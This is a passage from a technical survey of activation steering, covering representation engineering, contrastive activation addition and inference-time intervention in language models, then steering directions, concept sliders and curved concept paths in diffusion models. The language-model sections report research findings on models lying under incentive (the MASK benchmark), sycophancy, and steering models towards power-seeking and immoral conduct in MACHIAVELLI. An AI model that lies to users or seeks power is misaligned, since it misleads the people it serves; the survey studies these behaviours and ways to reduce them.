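Zou and colleagues used these values of α and β for honesty, so LoRRA's results on TruthfulQA did not depend on the reading vector. They attached LoRAs of rank 8 to the query and value matrices in the attention layers and trained for only 40 to 80 steps. They could then merge the LoRA into the weights, so the model ran at its normal speed. Concept sliders also train a LoRA towards a target built from contrasting prompts, but their target is a noise prediction.

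"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" also applied LoRRA to character, using prompts about playing a "power-seeking and immoral" or a "power-aversive and moral" character. The test was MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores a model's conduct in text adventure games. Steering the 7B model away from immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, with almost no loss of game reward. Steering towards them raised the scores to 110.0 and 108.0. On the 13B model, steering away had a similar effect, but steering towards these traits hardly changed either score.

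### Three related methods

Other groups developed similar methods in the same year. The methods differ mainly in the examples they use, how they turn these into a vector, and where they add it.

Activation addition, the single-pair method of Turner and colleagues, pads the two prompts to the same length, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's token by token at one layer, and adds the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% without steering.

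Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise. Each pair is two copies of a two-option question, one ending in "A" and the other in "B", where one letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They subtract the mean activation at the opposite's letter from the mean at the behaviour's letter, and add the result at every token after the user's prompt. "A" and "B" also produce different activations as letters, but this difference averages out if the behaviour is "A" about as often as it is "B".

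On Llama 2 13B, the average probability of choosing the hallucinated answer was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user regardless of the facts, fell from 0.63 to 0.56 with subtraction, but it also fell to 0.60 with addition. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a weakness in the method, which adds the same amount however strongly the model already shows the behaviour, so the steering strength alone does not determine the result.

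Inference-time intervention acts on attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on every head's output to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, and many were no better than chance. They kept the 48 most accurate heads and shifted each one's output along its truthful direction, measuring the shift in standard deviations. Because the shift is the same for every input, it can be stored in the model's bias terms and adds no computation. On Alpaca, a version of the original LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the method raised a score for answers that are both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1%.

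| Method | Examples | How it computes the vector | Where it adds the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT reading vector | 5 to 128 pairs, often without labels | first principal component of the differences | residual stream at several layers |
| Activation addition | one pair of prompts | a single difference, token by token | residual stream at one layer, near the start of the prompt |
| Contrastive activation addition | hundreds of question pairs | difference of means at the answer letter | residual stream at one layer, after the prompt |
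| Inference-time intervention | labelled true and false answers | difference of means for each selected head | outputs of the most accurate heads |

Li and colleagues use their probes to choose the heads but not the direction. They also tried the probe's direction, tuning the strength separately for each direction. On the original LLaMA 7B, the score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference of means.

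### Why detecting a concept is not controlling it

A probe's direction can detect honesty well because it cancels irrelevant variation. For example, a layer might compute two numbers. The first is 1 for honest text and 0 for dishonest text, plus an amount that depends on the topic. The second is that topic amount alone. Subtracting the second from the first detects honesty perfectly, so the best probe is (1, −1). The difference of means is (1, 0), which detects honesty less well because it leaves the topic amount in the score.

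For steering, the difference of means works better than the probe. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), to an activation raises the first number but also lowers the second, which changes the topic. If later layers use the first number for honesty, a step of length 1 along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.71, while the same step along the difference of means raises it by 1. A probe can also rely on a number that later layers don't use, so changing it has no effect on the output. This may be why logistic regression gave Zou and colleagues a direction that hardly steered the model.

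Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes. If d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix describing how activations vary among examples of the same class, each direction is

w = (Σ + kI)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix and k is a positive number. In the two-number example, if the topic amount has variance 1, this gives (1 + k, −1) up to scale. A small k gives nearly (1, −1), the best probe, while a very large k gives the difference of means.

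They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. This matters because in Li and colleagues' comparison, the difference of means changed the model's general predictions more than four times as much as the probe's direction, so stronger steering could explain some of its advantage.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, while the difference of means did so 60–89% of the time. On truthfulness, however, the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. The best steering direction lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did in 59 of 60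 combinations of model, layer and concept.

The difference of means can fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly. Yet adding the difference of means made the model invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues suspect that the difference captured how the prompts were built. They also built a refusal direction from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot", and found it nearly perpendicular to their detection directions. A direction rotated 15° from detection towards refusal made the model decline 73% and 60% of the questions about invented things in two new groups, with 1.8% false alarms.

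A likely reason is that recognizing that a name is unfamiliar and declining to answer are separate steps in the model, and contrast pairs of real and invented names differ only in the first. Contrasting refusals with answers would be a better way to find a direction that produces refusals. Galeone and colleagues also caution that the angle between two such directions does not predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

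The best layer for detection may not be the best for steering. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found that two layers of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 75% of the time at one and 58.3% at the other.

### Honesty and character in newer models

Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure lying separately from ignorance. They put a model in a situation with a reason to make a false claim, such as writing a press statement, then ask it neutral questions to establish what it believes. A claim that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. Of the 30 models they tested in early 2025, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Representation engineering improved honesty somewhat, but models still lied.

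Steering had a larger effect in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised the model's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the lie concerned a well-known fact or one given in the prompt, and smaller in situations less like those used to derive the vectors, such as requests for made-up statistics.

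Researchers have also extended the approach to personality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which an automatic procedure derives using only a written description of a trait. Each vector is again a difference of means. Subtracting it can suppress an unwanted trait that a model picked up during fine-tuning, and researchers can monitor the trait by taking the vector's dot product with the activations. Later work made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, one for each end, and combined them to control several traits at once.

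#### Where the vectors stop working

Honesty vectors change whether a model answers more than they improve its answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points where the models had given wrong answers that varied when the question was repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had consistently repeated the same wrong answer. When a model was capable of giving the correct answer, steering produced it in 3–11% of cases, about as often as a random vector did. Honesty vectors may therefore reduce guessing but do little to prevent confident mistakes.

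Steering also works less well on data other than the set that produced the vector. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA shift unchanged to three other sets of questions, and LLaMA 7B's accuracy rose by only 1.5 to 4.7 points on each.

Studies disagree about how general truth directions are, even for reading. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for truth generalised well, and that more capable models represented truth more consistently when a statement was negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) kept the subject the same but made the task harder, and its probes got much worse once checking a statement took a few steps of computation. Their performance also depended on the layer and the instructions. Both findings could hold if models represent the truth of a statement clearly only when they can work it out easily. A direction found from simple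 facts would then be least reliable on difficult questions, where people most need it.

A vector moved to another model loses more of its effect as a steering vector than as a probe. Sadeghi and Becker used ordinary text to fit affine maps between the activations of their three models. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of their advantage over chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of 12 cases.

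*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models' written reasoning disclose what influenced their answers. The vectors generalised only partly. Four ways of building them gave similar results, and success depended more on the dataset a vector was applied to than on the dataset it was built from. The paper acknowledges that choosing the layer with the most accurate probe for steering was a weakness in its design. The probes had overfitted their training data, and an accurate probe does not guarantee a good place to steer.

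## Smiles and ageing in the activations of diffusion models

Whether a visual concept is linear in a diffusion model depends on what "linear" means. Adding one vector can often make many different faces smile, as it can in a GAN, and a larger multiple of the vector usually gives a broader smile. But along a straight path from a child's face to an old one, the face may stay young for most of the way and then jump to old, with little middle age in between.

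### Why the GAN recipe did not carry over

In a GAN, the latent code is an obvious place to add a vector. A diffusion model has no single latent code and instead updates a noisy grid, the same size as the image (or its compressed latent), at every timestep.

The starting noise is the closest thing to a latent code in a diffusion model. The sampling method DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models, 2020) adds no fresh noise at each timestep, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. DDIM can also run in reverse to recover a photograph's starting noise almost exactly, whereas finding a photograph's latent code in a GAN is difficult. But *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) points out that a GAN's latent space parameterizes the possible images, while a diffusion model's noise space is not low-dimensional. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and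 Uh, 2022) reports that adjusting the starting noise to add an attribute distorts the picture or changes the wrong thing.

Another option is to shift the noise prediction at every timestep. A DDIM step consists of two terms:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ
Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ
Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Pₜ is the clean image that the model predicts at this point, and Dₜ puts back the noise that the next timestep expects. Adding Δ to the noise prediction ε̂ lowers the first term and raises the second, so the next image changes by only

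(√(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) − √(1 − ᾱₜ)/√(1 − βₜ)) · Δ

With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the bracket is 0.960 − 0.965, or about −0.005, halfway through 1,000 timesteps. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the two changes cancel out. When they shifted both terms, the finished pictures looked almost unchanged.

This argument covers only a single small step. If the program took 40 large steps instead of 1,000 small ones, about an eighth of the change to Pₜ would remain at the same point. Small changes can also add up if they are in the same direction. Classifier-free guidance shifts the noise prediction in both terms and alters pictures a great deal.

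### h-space

Kwon and colleagues put the altered noise prediction into Pₜ only and kept the original in Dₜ, which they call the asymmetric reverse process. In the halfway step above, a change of 1 in the prediction now moves the next image by 0.96 instead of 0.005. They also altered activations inside the U-Net, because a shift of the noise prediction fitted to one face distorted other faces.

Kwon and colleagues chose to edit the bottleneck, the narrow middle of the U-Net. In one model that makes 256 × 256 faces, the bottleneck has 512 numbers at each of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768 in total, a sixth as many as in the picture. They named its activations over all timesteps h-space. An edit adds a shift Δhₜ to the bottleneck activation hₜ.

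They found the shift for a smile with the help of CLIP. Write ΔT for CLIP's vector for "smiling face" minus its vector for "face", and ΔI for its vector for the edited image minus its vector for the original. Training adjusts the shift to reduce

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

together with a penalty for changing the image more than necessary. The contrast therefore comes from words, although the model being steered takes no prompt.

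Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only in the early timesteps, because these determine the general content of the picture. They stop once the predicted clean image is within an LPIPS distance of 0.33 of the finished one. For bigger changes, such as turning a photograph into a Pixar character, they continue for longer. In the last timesteps they add fresh noise, which improves the image quality.

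They give several reasons for calling h-space linear:

- A shift that they fitted to one face also added a smile to other faces. The average of the shifts for 20 random faces worked almost equally well.
- Multiplying the shift by a larger number gave a broader smile. A negative number reduced the smile, although training had used only positive ones.
- Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced all three changes at once.
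- A single shift, averaged over the timesteps, gave nearly the same pictures as a separate shift for each.

All of this evidence consists of example pictures, not measurements. For most of the other results, Kwon and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a small network that computes a new shift for each image and timestep. Training it took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. In a study comparing this method with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute, 80 people preferred the h-space edits overall in 95% of comparisons for ordinary face attributes, 77% for churches and 63% for changes outside the training data, such as the Pixar style. The study shows that the bottleneck is a good place to edit, but it did not test whether one vector suits every face. A fixed vector may also work for smiles only because the change from a neutral face is small, since a short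 stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

The edits seldom changed a picture's overall style or the objects around its main subject, even though h-space contains information about style. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that works by different artists formed separate clusters there at all four noise levels it tested. As with honesty in language models, being able to tell two styles apart does not guarantee that a vector can change one into the other. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on Kwon and colleagues' three-stage editing process.

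### Principal components and averages

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found directions in h-space without CLIP by applying the methods of the GAN papers. They generated random faces, ran principal component analysis on the bottleneck activations at each timestep, and joined the matching components from all timesteps into one direction. Some of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length barely changed the picture, and longer ones ruined it.

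Components from models of churches and bedrooms were harder to interpret, probably because the bottleneck preserves the picture's rough spatial layout. In centred portraits the mouth is always in about the same place, so a vector can change the activations there, but a bed or a window can be almost anywhere in a room.

To find directions for named attributes, Haas and colleagues scored generated faces with a classifier, then subtracted the mean activation of the lowest-scoring faces from that of the highest-scoring ones. A few examples were enough to find a smile direction in h-space, while a comparable direction in the starting noise took more than 200. When the researchers added the shift to both Pₜ and Dₜ, the edits were weaker than with the asymmetric process but still worked, and each timestep needed one run of the U-Net instead of two.

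The bottleneck holds only part of the information about an image. When Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two images of faces, features such as gender were swapped too, but the backgrounds stayed the same. A U-Net also has skip connections, which carry information around the bottleneck.

#### Entanglement in h-space

The difference of means again included unwanted attributes, so Haas and colleagues subtracted the overlap between directions, as Shen and colleagues had done for GANs. They then edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to measure the average change in five attributes.

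| Direction | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, original | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Smile, corrected | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, corrected | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, corrected | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

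The original glasses direction changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. After the correction, every direction affected its own attribute most, although the glasses direction now affected hats almost as much as glasses. Ageing a face still changed the glasses score by 0.38, only slightly less than before. Age and glasses had also been hard to separate in StyleGAN.

CLIP may associate glasses with age, which could have contributed to these numbers. Four of the five original directions, including the gender direction, changed the gender score by exactly 0.66, so that score may have reached its maximum.

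### Directions that depend on the image

Averages over many faces miss small, local changes such as closing the eyes. To find these, Haas and colleagues took one picture and looked for the small changes to its bottleneck activations that would most affect the noise prediction. These directions are the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the prediction responds to small changes in the bottleneck. Some of them opened and closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows. A mask limited the search to one part of the picture. Although each direction came from a single face, it had a similar effect on others.

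Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, looked for directions in the noisy image xₜ instead. They measured the length of a small change v by its effect on the bottleneck. With J as the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to the bottleneck, this is

‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

The bottleneck responds most to the directions that are longest by this measure. Adding one of them to the noisy image at a single, well-chosen timestep was enough to edit the picture, without further training.

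J depends on the image, so the directions do too. Suppose one bottleneck number is the product of two pixel values, h = x₁x₂. Increasing x₂ raises h fastest when the pixels are (3, 0), while increasing x₁ does when they are (0, 3). A concept that is a straight line in the bottleneck can therefore have no fixed direction in the noisy image.

To transfer curly hair from one person to another, Park and colleagues convert the curly-hair direction from the first person's image into a bottleneck direction, project it onto the directions available to the second image, and convert the result back. This procedure relies on Kwon and colleagues' assumption that the bottleneck is nearly flat. Successful transfers are consistent with that assumption but don't test it independently.

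Some of their measurements do concern the bottleneck itself. The directions it responds to differed more and more between images as denoising went on, which is another reason to steer early. These directions were similar across timesteps in models of faces and flowers, but not in a model of ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs. The evidence that one vector works at every timestep may therefore partly reflect the use of neatly aligned portraits.

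### Contrast pairs in a diffusion transformer

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, but concepts are still easy to locate in their activations. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, 2025) used linear projections of attention layer outputs to produce sharp maps of where each concept appears in an image. On a standard image segmentation test, these maps beat 15 other methods that need no training for the task. This is good evidence that concepts can be read linearly from the activations, but not that they can be steered.

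The language-model recipe works with few changes on PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer that receives its prompt through cross-attention:

1. Write 35 contrast pairs of prompts, such as one about a happy person in a park and one about a sad person in a park.
2. Run the model on both. At each layer and each of the 20 timesteps, record what cross-attention adds to the residual stream, averaged over all patches.
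3. Take the difference of means, which gives a separate vector for every layer and timestep.
4. At each timestep, divide the vectors of all layers by their joint length. The layers in which the concept is strongest still get the largest push, and one number controls the strength of them all.
5. While generating, add the vectors only in the run with the prompt, not in the run with the empty prompt.

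Classifier-free guidance therefore multiplies the effect of the vectors too, in this case by 4.5.

Raising the steering strength made expressions such as happiness and surprise gradually more intense. The vector for surprise came only from prompts about people, but it also gave a cat a surprised look. It combined smoothly with a vector for watercolour painting. The method also worked on a related model, PixArt-Σ. It worked best for expressions, styles and other properties of the whole picture. Small or local details were harder to control, as one would expect from vectors that shift every patch in the same way.

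Subtracting vectors was less reliable than adding them. It often failed to suppress the concept, and subtracting one concept while adding another gave unstable results. If a concept were simply a position along a line, subtraction should work as well as addition. One likely explanation is that the prompt reintroduces the concept at every layer and timestep. This would also explain why subtracting the smile direction worked in h-space, since the models that Kwon and colleagues steered had no prompt.

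When the direction came from principal component analysis, the first two components together gave better pictures than the first alone, a hint that a concept may need more than one dimension.

### A vector for each token

FLUX.1 is a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. In its first 19 blocks, the text tokens and the image patches have separate residual streams but attend to each other. The dev version of the model takes dozens of timesteps, and the faster schnell version takes one to four.

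*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text stream of FLUX.1, mainly to remove concepts. It computes a difference of means from as few as 20 contrast pairs, but keeps a separate vector for each token position in the prompt instead of averaging over positions.

The method adds the vectors to the whole stream after a block, not just to the block's contribution. Suppose the stream is 1 without the concept and the block adds 2, giving 3. With the concept, the stream is 4 and the block adds 5, giving 9. Correcting only the block's contribution changes the 2 to 5 and gives 1 + 5 = 6, whereas correcting the sum gives the desired 9.

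The strength varies with the prompt and with the state of the model:

strength ≈ γ · c · p/(1 − p)

Here the user sets γ. The factor c is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, clipped between 0 and a fixed limit. A linear classifier estimates p, the probability that the concept is still present in the current activations. The last factor is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9, unless capped at a lower value. Unrelated prompts therefore get little or no steering, and steering weakens once the concept is gone. Konovalova and colleagues found that they could leave out c when removing a single concept, but needed it when removing several at once.

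The direction hardly needs to change between timesteps. Vectors from the first timestep worked about as well as vectors computed separately for each one, and vectors from the schnell version also worked on dev. This result resembles the averaged shift in h-space, but these vectors apply to text tokens, which start every timestep from the same encoded prompt. Image activations change much more during denoising, so a fixed vector may not work as well for them.

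In tests on everyday attributes, people counted how many pictures still showed the attribute that SHIFT was supposed to remove. At the highest strength, smiles fell from 71.8% of pictures to 47.4%, glasses from 93.2% to 52.2%, and hats from 90.0% to 47.8%. More than half of each attribute remained even with a vector for each token, which again suggests that subtraction is difficult. Stronger steering also moved the pictures further from the unsteered ones, with FID for the smile edits rising from 59 at the lowest strength to 94 at the highest.

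A slider can change an image smoothly without moving activations along a fixed direction. The age slider in Stable Diffusion XL does this by changing weights. For *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) trained a small network that rescales and shifts U-Net activations according to the prompt, mainly in late timesteps. One number sets the strength of the whole change. For all four art styles they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, every increase in this number made the style stronger and the content less like the original. A fixed direction achieved only about 69% as much change in style for the same loss of content.

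### Five stages of ageing

Most of these tests compare two states, such as smiling and not smiling. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) studied the states in between by writing prompts for five ordered stages of each concept. For age, the stages were preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly, and the rest of the prompt described the same man against the same grey background. Other concepts included hair from straight to coily, weather from sunny to stormy, and an insect from caterpillar to butterfly.

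All five prompts started from the same noise, so the activations differed only because of the stage. Butt and colleagues ran FLUX.1-schnell for a single timestep and recorded what block 18 adds to each of the 4,096 image patches. When they set this contribution to zero, the attribute disappeared from the picture, so the later blocks evidently could not add it.

They first had to discard about 1% of the patches, because a few had activations 120 to 160 times as long as the median and would have made up about 99% of the squared error in any fit. Removing them did not visibly change the pictures. These outliers are also a problem for anyone who averages activations in this model.

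Butt and colleagues scored how far each of the three middle stages was from the line between the first and last stages. A score of 0 means that the stage is exactly on the line, and 1 means that its displacement from the first stage is at right angles to the line. Every middle stage of every concept scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

These scores do not necessarily show a smooth curve. Each stage has its own wording, and "teenage" may change a picture in ways that have nothing to do with being slightly older than a preteen, such as adding a different haircut. Averaging over many pictures does not remove these differences, so five points on a straight line could also look scattered if each word shifted its own score. Using several prompts for each stage would help to distinguish a curve from a straight line with shifts caused by the wording.

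#### Steering along a curve

Their method, KANSteer, replaces the fixed vector with a curve. An encoder e turns an activation x into a single number z, its position along the concept. A decoder γ turns a position back into a point in activation space. For each pair of stages i and j, with i before j, training reduces

‖γ(zⱼ) − γ(zᵢ) − (xⱼ − xᵢ)‖²

plus a penalty if a later stage gets a lower position than an earlier one. The activations x contain the face, background and everything else in the picture, but these largely cancel in the difference xⱼ − xᵢ. The decoder is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which here means that each coordinate of the curve is its own learned function of z.

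To steer by a strength α, the program finds the current position z and adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Suppose that each activation has two numbers and the curve passes through (0, 0) for young, (1, 1) for middle-aged and (2, 0) for old, at positions 0, 1 and 2. A straight path from young to old has its midpoint at (1, 0) and misses the point for middle age. KANSteer adds (1, 1) to move from youth to middle age and (1, −1) to move from middle age to old age.

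If the curve is straight, γ(z) = c + zw, where c is a starting point and w a direction. The change is then

[c + (z + α)w] − [c + zw] = αw

This no longer depends on z and is ordinary activation steering with the fixed vector w.

#### What the curve gains

Butt and colleagues compared the curve with a straight line on new pictures, choosing the best strength for each stage and method. Directional CLIP is the cosine between the change in the picture and the change in the prompt, both measured in CLIP's space, so higher is better. FID compares the steered pictures with pictures generated from each stage's prompts. The last column gives the share of the variation between stages that each method failed to reproduce in the activations.

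| Setting | Directional CLIP, line → curve | FID, line → curve | Unexplained variation, line → curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 timestep | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 | 62% → 47% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 timesteps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 | 49% → 45% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 | 54% → 48% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted to the first three stages only | 0.050 → 0.110 | 89.1 → 61.7 | 69% → 55% |

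The first three rows use one curve, fitted to activations from a single timestep. In the last row, the methods also had to produce two stages that were left out of the fitting. The curve did this better than a line, which would not be expected if it only fitted five unrelated points, so the result supports a continuous path.

Along the straight line, the images often stayed at the first stage and then changed abruptly. For example, straight hair stayed straight and then became curly, while the curve produced wavy hair in between. For the neutral face between sobbing and laughing, the directional CLIP score was −0.010 with the line and 0.093 with the curve.

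Some results differ from the averages. For the seasons on FLUX.1-schnell with one timestep, the line had the better directional CLIP score for summer (0.041 against 0.033) and autumn (0.155 against 0.098). Butt and colleagues describe the stages of age as close to a line, yet age shows one of the largest gains from the curve on FLUX.1-dev. For the middle-aged stage, the curve raised directional CLIP from 0.137 to 0.241 and cut LPIPS from 0.493 to 0.142.

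The learned curves are fairly close to straight lines. A straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation along the decoder's curve for hair curliness, and about 86% for facial expression. Yet when Butt and colleagues compared predicted and actual displacements for hair, the cosine was 0.88 for the curve and only 0.20 for their line. The best line through such a gentle curve should come much closer to the curve's score, so part of KANSteer's advantage may come from how they fitted the curve and the line. A comparison with Activation Transport would also be useful, since its affine maps can move different activations by different amounts without a curve.

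KANSteer's results are evidence against the claim that the straight path between two extremes passes through natural middle stages, at least at this point in FLUX.1. Fixed vectors could still add a concept, since the line usually reached the last stage, though with more damage to the picture. The results also don't refute the claim about h-space that one shift has the same effect on different faces. KANSteer relies on a similar assumption, because all pictures share one curve and differ only in where they start on it.

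### The circle of weekdays

Language models also have curved concepts, such as the circle of weekdays, which Butt and colleagues trace to work by Engels and colleagues in 2024. Each day has its own direction and is easy to identify, but no fixed vector means "one day later". On an evenly spaced circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, 154° apart. The week's seven steps average to zero because together they lead back to the start, so the difference of means cannot produce a "next day" vector, however many examples it uses.

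The circle is a counterexample only to the strong claim of linearity. It has no bearing on honesty or sentiment, which do not repeat in a cycle, and one can still steer a model towards Friday. Other researchers have found that language models represent character counts along curves, and some now steer text models along curves, for example by fitting a smooth path through the average activation of each state. A straight path can pass through regions that the model's activations do not normally occupy, which makes the text unnatural.

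A steering step that misses the curve matters less for weekdays than for ageing. Engels and colleagues observed that the model does not naturally represent anything between Monday and Tuesday, so a step that ends near the right day may be good enough. There are many natural faces between a young face and an old one, and someone moving an age control will want to stop at them.

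## The age slider in Stable Diffusion XL

Adding "old" to a prompt makes the person in the picture older, but it often changes much else, because even a small change in wording can produce a new pose, background and face. Words also give only coarse control. Gandikota and colleagues published concept sliders in November 2023 to deal with both problems. Each slider is a separate LoRA, and users adjust its scale while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

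### From a probability ratio to a training target

Three prompts define an age slider: a target concept c_t, such as "person", and two opposites, c₊ ("old person") and c₋ ("young person"). The slider should make an image X more probable if it fits "old" better than "young":

P_new(X|c_t) ∝ P(X|c_t) · (P(c₊|X) / P(c₋|X))^η

The number η sets how strongly the ratio affects a picture's probability. Suppose one picture has a probability of 0.8 of being "old" and 0.2 of being "young", and a second picture has the reverse. At η = 1, the formula multiplies the first picture's probability by 4 and the second's by 1/4, so the probability of the older face relative to the younger one increases 16-fold. At η = 2, it increases 256-fold.

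A diffusion model doesn't compute P(c₊|X), but Bayes' rule gives P(c₊|X) = P(X|c₊)P(c₊)/P(X). In the ratio, P(X) cancels out, and P(c₊)/P(c₋) is the same for every image. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image removes this constant:

∇log P_new(X|c_t) = ∇log P(X|c_t) + η(∇log P(X|c₊) − ∇log P(X|c₋))

At any one timestep, each gradient on the right is a noise prediction multiplied by the same negative number. Dividing by that number gives the training target, in which x is now a noisy image and ε̂ comes from the original, frozen model:

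target = ε̂(x, c_t) + η(ε̂(x, c₊) − ε̂(x, c₋))

If one coordinate of the prediction is 0.30 for "person", 0.45 for "old person" and 0.25 for "young person", then η = 2 gives 0.30 + 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.70. The last step of the derivation is an approximation, because reweighting clean images and then adding noise doesn't give quite the same distribution as reweighting noisy images.

Classifier-free guidance is a special case of this formula. With the empty prompt in place of both c_t and c₋, it becomes the guidance rule, with η as the guidance strength. The route from guidance to sliders went through the removal of concepts. In March 2023, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, divided an image's probability by P(c|X)^η to make an unwanted concept c less likely. Their target was guidance with its sign reversed:

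ε̂(x, ∅) − η(ε̂(x, c) − ε̂(x, ∅))

Other researchers had already combined concepts by adding and subtracting noise predictions during generation. The new idea was to store the change in a model's weights by training it on the result. Sliders replaced the single unwanted concept with a pair of opposites. They also used a LoRA. Tingrui Zhou, a co-author of *Concept Sliders*, had earlier written a program that erased concepts with a LoRA, which made the strength of the erasure adjustable.

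### Preservation prompts

One pair of prompts may not isolate age. If the model tends to draw old people as white men, the difference between "old person" and "young person" includes race and gender. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add preservation prompts, which name an attribute that should stay fixed, and put the same one on both sides of the contrast. With P as the set of these attributes, the target becomes

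ε̂(x, c_t) + η Σ_{p in P} (ε̂(x, (c₊, p)) − ε̂(x, (c₋, p)))

For age, P might be a list of races. Suppose the noise prediction has two numbers, one for age and one for race, and is (3, 2) for "old person" and (1, 0) for "young person". The difference, (2, 2), changes both age and race. If adding the same race to both prompts sets the second number to 1 in each, the difference is (2, 0) and changes only age. White had balanced the smile vector for the same reason.

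### Training on partly denoised images

Training needs no photographs, because the model makes its own examples:

1. Start from random noise and denoise it as far as some timestep t, with the slider attached and "person" as the prompt. This gives a half-finished image x.
2. Run the frozen model on x with the target prompt and with each pair of opposites, and combine the noise predictions into the target.
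3. Run the model with the slider on the same x, again with the prompt "person", and adjust the LoRA to bring its prediction closer to the target.

The slider thus learns from the kind of half-finished image it will later change. It also learns to produce the effect of "old" without that word in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues tested sliders that edit people on prompts such as "doctor" and "barista", and the edits worked on those prompts too.

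### Setting the strength and the starting point

Training fixes η, but users control the scale of the LoRA. Gandikota and colleagues report that raising the scale strengthens an edit in the same way as retraining with a larger η. The two effects can't match exactly at every setting, because doubling a change in the weights doesn't double the change in a nonlinear network's output.

Negative scales work well for concepts with a true opposite, such as expensive and cheap. The negative range is limited for glasses, because a face without glasses has nothing left to remove.

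The slider stays off for the first steps of denoising so that the original model sets the composition before the slider changes the face. Starting later preserves more of the picture but weakens the edit. In a test on 2,500 images, the best compromise was to switch the slider on between timesteps 850 and 750 of 1,000, counting down from pure noise, which leaves the noisiest 15–25% of the process to the original model alone. The delay also allows larger slider scales before the picture becomes badly distorted.

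### How well the age slider works

Gandikota and colleagues compared sliders with two prompt-based editing methods. Prompt-to-Prompt adds a word such as "old" to the prompt and uses the original picture's cross-attention to keep the new picture similar. Composition adds the noise prediction for "old person" during generation, also after a delay. The table shows the change in CLIP score (higher is better), followed by LPIPS (lower is better).

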